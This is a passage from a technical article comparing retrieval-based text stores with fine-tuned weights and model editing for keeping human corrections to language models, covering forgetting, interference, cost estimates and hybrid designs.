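A few correct answers are also weak evidence that an entry is redundant. Suppose the new model answers correctly 80% of the time without the entry, and runs are independent. It would still pass all eight runs 17% of the time (0.8⁸), so an eight-run test would wrongly retire about one such entry in six. With 20 runs, that falls to about 1%. An entry about a nut allergy should stay in the store however well the model does without it.

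*Learning to Remember* recommends versioning, retirement and rollback for stored procedures. The same practices make sense for corrections, since a developer may need to restore a retired entry if a problem appears or if the next model repeats behavior the entry had corrected.

### What would this cost for 10,000 entries?

This rough cost estimate uses invented but plausible figures. Running three requests four times each, both with and without the entry, produces 24 answers per entry, or 240,000 answers for 10,000 entries. Suppose each answer takes 1,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens, and the model costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. Suppose also that a language model grades each answer, using 1,000 input tokens and 50 output tokens.

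| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generating answers | 240 million tokens in, 72 million out | $600 |
| Grading answers | 240 million tokens in, 12 million out | $300 |
| Human review of 5% of entries | 500 entries, 3 minutes each, $40 an hour | $1,000 |
| Total | | $1,900 |

Rebuilding the index would probably add less than a dollar for entries of 40 tokens each. The estimate depends most on the type of task. If each request starts an agent that reads 50,000 tokens, the input for generating answers alone costs $12,000. If 20% of the entries need human review, the review will take 100 hours instead of 25.

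Retraining an adapter could cost less than this test. If each of the 10,000 corrections becomes a 1,300-token training example and each example is used three times, training covers 39 million tokens and costs $195 at an assumed $5 per million. Someone also has to write or generate the examples, and the adapter then needs its own test, which costs roughly as much as testing the text store.

Testing corrections one at a time is much harder with the adapter than with a text store. Leaving an entry out of a text store only requires dropping a line from the prompt. The direct way to leave one out of the adapter is to retrain it without that example, and doing this for all 10,000 would cost nearly $2 million.

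Even $1,900 adds up if upgrades are frequent. Google released versions 3.5 to 3.8 of Gemini Flash within about three and a half months in 2026, according to Yu and colleagues. A developer could first test a random sample of 400 entries, which costs 4% as much and estimates the share that no longer work to within about five percentage points. Goyal and Ray tried a similar shortcut, using 20 questions to predict accuracy on the other 140. Their predictions were off by about ten points on average, so they recommend the shortcut for stopping an obviously bad upgrade, but not for approving one.

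Testing a sample also doesn't show which of the other 9,600 entries have failed. Developers should therefore test every entry where a mistake could do serious harm. They could leave minor entries, such as comma preferences, until a user complains.

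## Are fine-tuned weights any better at holding many corrections?

A correction trained into a model's weights doesn't need a retriever or take up room in the prompt, so it avoids two of the ways a text store fails as it grows. But all the corrections share the same weights, and training on one can change how well the model follows another.

### Why training on one correction affects others

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how unlikely the model is to give the desired answer. The gradient for an example lists how much its loss would change if each weight increased slightly. One training step on example i changes the weights θ to

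θ′ = θ − η gᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient for that example and η is the size of the step. If the step is small, the loss on another example j changes by about

−η (gᵢ · gⱼ)

The dot product gᵢ · gⱼ multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. Learning i also helps with j when the dot product is positive, makes the model worse at j when it is negative, and has little effect on j when it is close to zero.

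In a toy model with only two weights, the correction "Keep refund emails short" might have the gradient (1, 0), and "Explain why we refused the refund" might have (−0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is −0.6, so training on the first with a step size of 0.1 would raise the loss on the second by 0.06.

In a real model, a single training step usually does little damage, but the damage can add up. Suppose 10,000 later steps raise the loss on an old correction by an average of 0.0001 each. The loss then rises by 1 in total. Because the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the desired answer's probability, that answer becomes about 2.7 times less likely.

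The formula also suggests two remedies. Developers can make successive updates point in unrelated directions, or change only a few weights at a time so that most of the weights an old correction depends on stay the same.

A text store doesn't have this problem, because adding an entry doesn't change the wording of older ones, though it can push them out of the prompt.

### From a few hundred edits to half a million

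Model editing changes selected weights to correct one fact at a time, so it is the closest equivalent, within a model's weights, to storing corrections one by one. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) made up to 1,000 edits in a row to two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. No two edits concerned the same subject, so contradictions between edits can't explain the forgetting.

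With an editing method called ROME, almost every new edit succeeded at first, but the model gradually lost earlier ones. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit erased nearly all the earlier ones, made new ones fail and left the model failing at ordinary language tasks. Such "disabling edits" moved the edited layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did. Plain fine-tuning of the same layer caused no sudden collapse, but the model retained only a handful of earlier edits at any time.

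Later methods can make many more edits before the model degrades. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) traced the damage to overfitting on the edited facts and to disproportionate growth of the edited weights. By limiting both, they made 10,000 edits without lowering the model's performance on other tasks.

*More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why several recent editors stay so stable over many edits. These editors keep a running average of the gradients from all edits so far, subtract it from each new gradient, and rescale the result. This removes the direction that all the edits share. What remains is mostly specific to one edit, so successive updates are nearly perpendicular and interfere less, as the first-order account predicts. Early edits also help later ones by making the running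 average more accurate.

Their own editor, StableEdit, held up well on WikiBigEdit, a collection of real changes to the Wikidata database. The table shows the percentage of edited facts each model got right.

| Model | Before editing | After about 17,000 edits | After 500,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 39.1 | 78.9 | 74.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 24.9 | 81.2 | 72.4 |
| GPT-J-6B | 30.0 | 75.1 | 71.5 |

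The decline is modest given nearly 30 times as many edits. Llama stayed close to its original performance on five general language tasks over 30,000 edits.

However, Ma and colleagues applied the edits 100 at a time, so 500,000 edits meant 5,000 updates to the weights. Batch size may matter a lot. In one of their tests on Llama-3, an older method, AlphaEdit, still got 86% of edited facts right after 20,000 edits. In *MEMOIR* (2025), AlphaEdit scored 2% after 15,000 edits on the same dataset, also with a Llama-3 model. Batch size could explain the gap, though the experiments may differ in other ways. Corrections from users arrive one at a time, so a developer who wanted to batch them would have to store them somewhere first.

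Other recent tests are less encouraging. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) measures whether edited models can still use the new facts when following instructions. The best method on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40. *HiEdit* (2026) changes fewer weights by choosing different layers for different edits. In its examples, both early and recent edits still work after 20,000 edits, while rival methods often produce broken text or lose the early edits.

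*Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes forgetting from interference. After 250 edits, models edited by fine-tuning scored much higher on recent edits than on early ones, which is forgetting. Models edited with WISE, which keeps altered copies of some weights and chooses between them for each question, scored as badly on recent edits as on early ones, which fits interference among the accumulated edits.

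A model can also fail to apply a correction trained into its weights when a request is worded differently, which is similar to a retrieval miss. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli edited facts in a model using questions, such as who designed a certain villa, and then asked it to complete sentences like "The architect of the villa is". It failed about 70% of the time, even though it answered the original questions correctly.

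### Training on one set of preferences after another

Most human corrections concern behaviour, and a fact that an editor can swap is a poor model for them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LifeAlign*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on six sets of preferences in turn:

1. following instructions in conversations;
2. answering questions the way human experts do;
3. avoiding harmful replies;
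4. giving helpful replies;
5. balancing helpfulness with safety;
6. answering truthfully where people often hold false beliefs.

They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. To measure forgetting, they compared each task's score at the end with its score just after the model had learned it:

backward transfer = average of (final score − score just after learning)

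A negative value means later training hurt performance on earlier tasks. The table averages three measures of answer quality. Two are based on word overlap with a reference answer, and the third is based on grades from a language model.

| Training method | Backward transfer | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| One task after another, no protection | −13.36 | 22.34 |
| Penalty for changing important weights (EWC) | −8.75 | 26.09 |
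| Replay of stored examples (ER) | −4.46 | 32.22 |
| Separate learned prompts (L2P) | +1.85 | 18.81 |
| LifeAlign | +0.91 | 37.67 |
| All six tasks together | – | 38.00 |

Without protection against forgetting, the model lost a lot of what it had learned. LifeAlign lost nothing on average and nearly matched a model trained on everything at once. L2P's positive score is misleading because its low final score suggests it had learned little to forget.

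LifeAlign combines three methods. It replays examples from earlier tasks, and it multiplies the DPO loss for each pair of answers by

(1 − σ(r))²

where r measures how strongly the model already favours the preferred answer, and σ converts r into a probability between 0 and 1. A pair at 0.1 gets a weight of 0.81, while a pair at 0.9 gets only 0.01. Training therefore concentrates on preferences the model hasn't learned yet or has forgotten. Finally, LifeAlign compares each new weight update with earlier ones and halves the part that points in the same directions, so the update interferes less with what the model already learned.

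Without the last two methods, backward transfer on the language model's grades was −7.02, compared with +1.31 for the full system. Halving the overlap accounted for more of this difference than reweighting the loss.

Six broad tasks are a much smaller test than 10,000 separate corrections. LifeAlign keeps a record of each past update to compare with new ones, so treating every correction as its own task would require thousands of records. It also needs a stored sample of old examples, so the best parametric method in this comparison depends partly on a non-parametric memory. Li and colleagues hope to remove that requirement because stored examples raise privacy concerns.

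### How a stable average hides lost answers

Forgetting can look negligible when developers measure only general ability. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) updated six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters by training them on recent web pages. The models' average accuracy on 13 general benchmarks changed by at most 0.01. Five of the six also got better at questions about events from before their original training ended.

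Part of the reason is that web crawls overlap. Only 30% to 40% of the addresses in the new data had never appeared in an earlier crawl, so training on new pages also rehearsed old material. A stream of human corrections doesn't automatically provide that rehearsal.

Öncel and colleagues then looked at individual answers. The table shows the percentage of true/false questions about older events that changed in each direction.

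| Model | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 26.0 | 9.3 | +16.7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20.7 | 13.1 | +7.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2 | 8.5 | −0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.7 | 10.2 | −2.5 |

Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy barely moved, yet about one answer in six switched between right and wrong.

Across 191 measurements with different models and training settings, losses rose with gains roughly as

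share lost = 0.60 × share gained + 2.5 percentage points

An update that fixed 10% of the questions would thus be expected to break 8.5%, for a net gain of 1.5 points. Some of these changes are probably noise, since a model that guesses on a true/false question can easily guess differently after any update. Losses on multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses are rarer, were usually smaller. But no setting produced large gains with almost no losses.

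These experiments used general web text as training data, so they don't measure how many human corrections survive an update. They do show that a developer can't determine this from good benchmark scores. The developer would have to test the corrections directly, as with a new base model.

### Who wanted what?

Training also changes what happens to disagreements. Developers often train a single model on comparisons from many people, and the usual formula gives each answer a score r such that

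P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

If 60% of comparisons favour a comma before "and", the scores with and without the comma differ by about 0.41, whether 60% of people always want it or everyone wants it in 60% of documents. Researchers call the missing information, here who made each comparison and for which document, hidden context. Without it, the model learns one tendency, and nobody can tell from the scores whose preference that reflects.

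With three or more options, the scores can also go against the majority. Suppose 100 people rank the possible lengths of a reply:

- 60 prefer short to medium, and medium to long;
- 40 prefer medium to long, and long to short.

Short beats each of the other lengths by 60 to 40. But if everyone compares every pair once, medium collects 140 wins (40 against short and 100 against long), short collects 120 and long 40. The fitted scores follow these totals, so training favours medium replies. Voting theorists call this method the Borda count. Medium may well be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the developers may never have chosen this voting rule, and a different rule would have produced short replies.

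DPO is based on the same formula, so it has the same problem when different people's preferences are pooled. Developers can avoid this by training a separate adapter for each user or by including the user's identity in every example. Both require recording who made each correction, information a text store also needs to keep two editors' comma preferences apart.

### Comparing the two approaches directly

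The largest direct comparison is in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* by Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025). They created WikiBigEdit, a stream of 506,035 factual updates, and gave it to five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in eight large batches. For the text store, they saved each question with its answer and retrieved the two closest entries for every new question.

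The methods failed at very different sizes:

- ROME and a related editor, MEMIT, collapsed within the first few hundred updates.
- WISE declined steadily and was no better than the original model by 10,000.
- Fine-tuning with LoRA worked well up to about 100,000, then deteriorated.
- LoRA with merging, which blends the adapter's old and new weights after each batch, learned less at first but stayed stable to the end.
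- The text store scored highest throughout. It answered the stored questions almost perfectly, reworded ones 78.6% of the time and ones written in a character's voice 66.2% of the time.

The text store still got worse at reworded questions about older facts as new entries were added. Thede and colleagues compare this to catastrophic forgetting, though every old entry was still in the store and the retriever just found it less often. When a question required two stored facts, the retriever found both only 10% of the time, and the store barely helped.

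StableEdit has since narrowed the gap. After 500,000 edits from the same collection, its models answered 65% to 68% of reworded questions correctly and 57% to 60% of those in a character's voice. But the unedited models also scored higher in that study than in the original one, which suggests more lenient scoring, so the true gap could be larger.

A text store also depends on a good retriever. Mitchell and colleagues' SERAC, from 2022, keeps edits in an external memory instead of changing the base model, so it doesn't matter whether the edits arrive together or one after another, as *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) points out. In *UniEdit* (2025), SERAC and GRACE, another editor that retrieves stored edits, both held up better than the other methods as edits accumulated. On related questions, GRACE did barely better than an unedited model, but SERAC, which learns from example edits how to find relevant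 ones, did well.

*MEMOIR* shows the same weakness in GRACE after 15,000 edits to a Llama-3 model. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Method | Edited questions | Reworded questions | Unrelated answers left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.99 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.43 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| MEMOIR | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

MEMOIR is designed to overwrite as little as possible with each edit. It misses some of the original questions that GRACE gets right, but it handles rewording far better. Testing only the original questions would favor GRACE, even though users rarely repeat a request word for word.

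All of these comparisons involve facts. *Sample Efficient Alignment Learning With Episodic Control* (Do, Tran and colleagues, 2025) compares the approaches on preferences when feedback is scarce. Its system, ALEC, stores embeddings of prompts and partly written answers, each with a score for how good the finished answer was. When the model writes something new, it proposes 15 continuations. ALEC estimates each one's value from similar stored texts and picks the best. If the top two estimates are too close, the model chooses instead.

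The scores came from a reward model, which predicts human ratings, and each method could query it only 1,000 times. The table shows how often each method's answers beat the unaided model's, averaged over three tasks: being harmless, being helpful and summarising. A rate of 50% means no improvement.

| Base model | ALEC | DPO, better of two settings | Best trained scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 58.4% | 50.2% | 52.2% |
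| Vicuna-7B | 59.8% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.9% | 50.6% | 48.8% |

DPO learned almost nothing from so little feedback, while ALEC improved all three models. ALEC's advantage was greatest on harmlessness, where Vicuna with ALEC won 73% of comparisons. On summaries, at least one trained scorer beat ALEC for each model.

Unlike an alignment memory, ALEC stores numbers instead of people's remarks, so nobody can read an entry and learn what someone wanted. Each new entry also adjusts the scores of similar ones, so deleting it doesn't undo those changes. This is a form of interference inside a non-parametric memory.

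These results fit the common expectation that memory does better with little feedback and training catches up as feedback accumulates, but Do and colleagues report only one amount of feedback in this comparison. MemoryBench's fine-tuning test, which used a few hundred liked answers, didn't clearly favour either approach. No published study seems to compare the two across different numbers of human corrections, so nobody knows whether training catches up, or how many corrections that would take.

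### What each approach costs and what it makes possible

The clearest advantage of training is that corrections require no extra computation per query once developers have merged the adapter into the weights. But in the experiment by Thede and colleagues, the text store at most doubled the time each answer took, even with half a million entries.

At the invented prices used in the upgrade estimate, training on 10,000 corrections costs $195. Retrieving five corrections of 40 tokens each adds 200 tokens to a prompt, or $0.0002 at $1 per million tokens, so retrieval would cost as much as training after about a million queries. Putting all 10,000 corrections in every prompt would add $0.40 per query and match the training cost after about 500 queries. These rough figures leave out the cost of testing, running the retriever and retraining whenever corrections change.

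| | Text store | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Entries stay intact, but the retriever finds a smaller share of them | New updates can weaken old corrections, though replay and recent editors reduce the loss |
| Conflict | Both sides can stay, with their authors' names | Pooled training blends them into one tendency |
| Cost per query | Extra tokens and a search | Nothing extra after merging |
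| Visibility of failure | A log shows whether the retriever found the entry | Only a test of the model's behaviour reveals the loss |
| Reversing one correction | Delete or mark the entry, and rewrite any summary based on it | Retrain without the example, or undo the whole update |

LoRA makes it easy to undo a whole update, as Öncel and colleagues note, because the base weights stay unchanged. But if the update contained 500 corrections, undoing it to remove one also removes the other 499. Training the model to do the opposite of that one correction takes less compute than retraining on the rest, but it is another update with its own side effects.

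This difference matters most when a correction turns out to be harmful or contains something private. If a user asks a company to delete a remark about her health, the company can remove it from a text store. But if the company has already trained a model on the remark, deleting the text doesn't remove whatever the model learned from it.

### Storing corrections until the next round of training

Madaan and colleagues proposed using MemPrompt as a temporary store between rounds of retraining. Later evidence supports part of that design. New corrections work as soon as the software saves them, and waiting to retrain lets developers train on large batches. Developers can also check corrections before training on them, while a bad one is still easy to remove.

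Training suits corrections that apply to nearly every answer and that all users share, such as avoiding a common factual error, because they would otherwise take up space in every prompt. Corrections that are private, disputed or likely to change are better left as text. Rare ones are too, because the model may forget them between the few times they apply.

Repeated training could still gradually erase corrections. If each monthly round preserved 98% of earlier corrections, only about 78% would remain after a year (0.98¹²). The obvious protection is to train on a sample of old corrections along with the new ones, as LifeAlign does with its examples. This requires keeping the original text, so the store would no longer be temporary.

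*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious way to move recent information into weights. The model alternates between taking in new material and "sleeping", when it adds a small set of new weights and freezes the rest. The updated model then writes text, and training pushes its word probabilities towards those of the pre-update model, which acts as a teacher. A second step uses reinforcement learning to reward the updated model for continuing the teacher's text in a similar way.

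On-policy training, in which a model learns from text it writes itself, may reduce forgetting because it corrects answers the model would give instead of pulling it towards someone else's wording. Freezing the old weights also helps, but old behaviour can still change because the new weights contribute to the same answers.

With Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, the method achieved the highest accuracy on three text-classification tasks in which new categories kept arriving, beating both a model that kept the examples in its prompt and one that used EWC. One task was to sort bank customers' questions by topic, and each question had a single right answer. Those experiments don't show whether a model could absorb thousands of remarks about tone from people who disagree.

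The hybrid can also apply a correction twice, because after training the correction may exist in both the weights and the store. If the dentist's assistant has learned to write reminders half as long, and the entry "cut them by half" is still in the prompt, patients could get reminders a quarter of the original length. Developers therefore need to repeat the upgrade test after each round of training to find entries that the new weights have made redundant or harmful.
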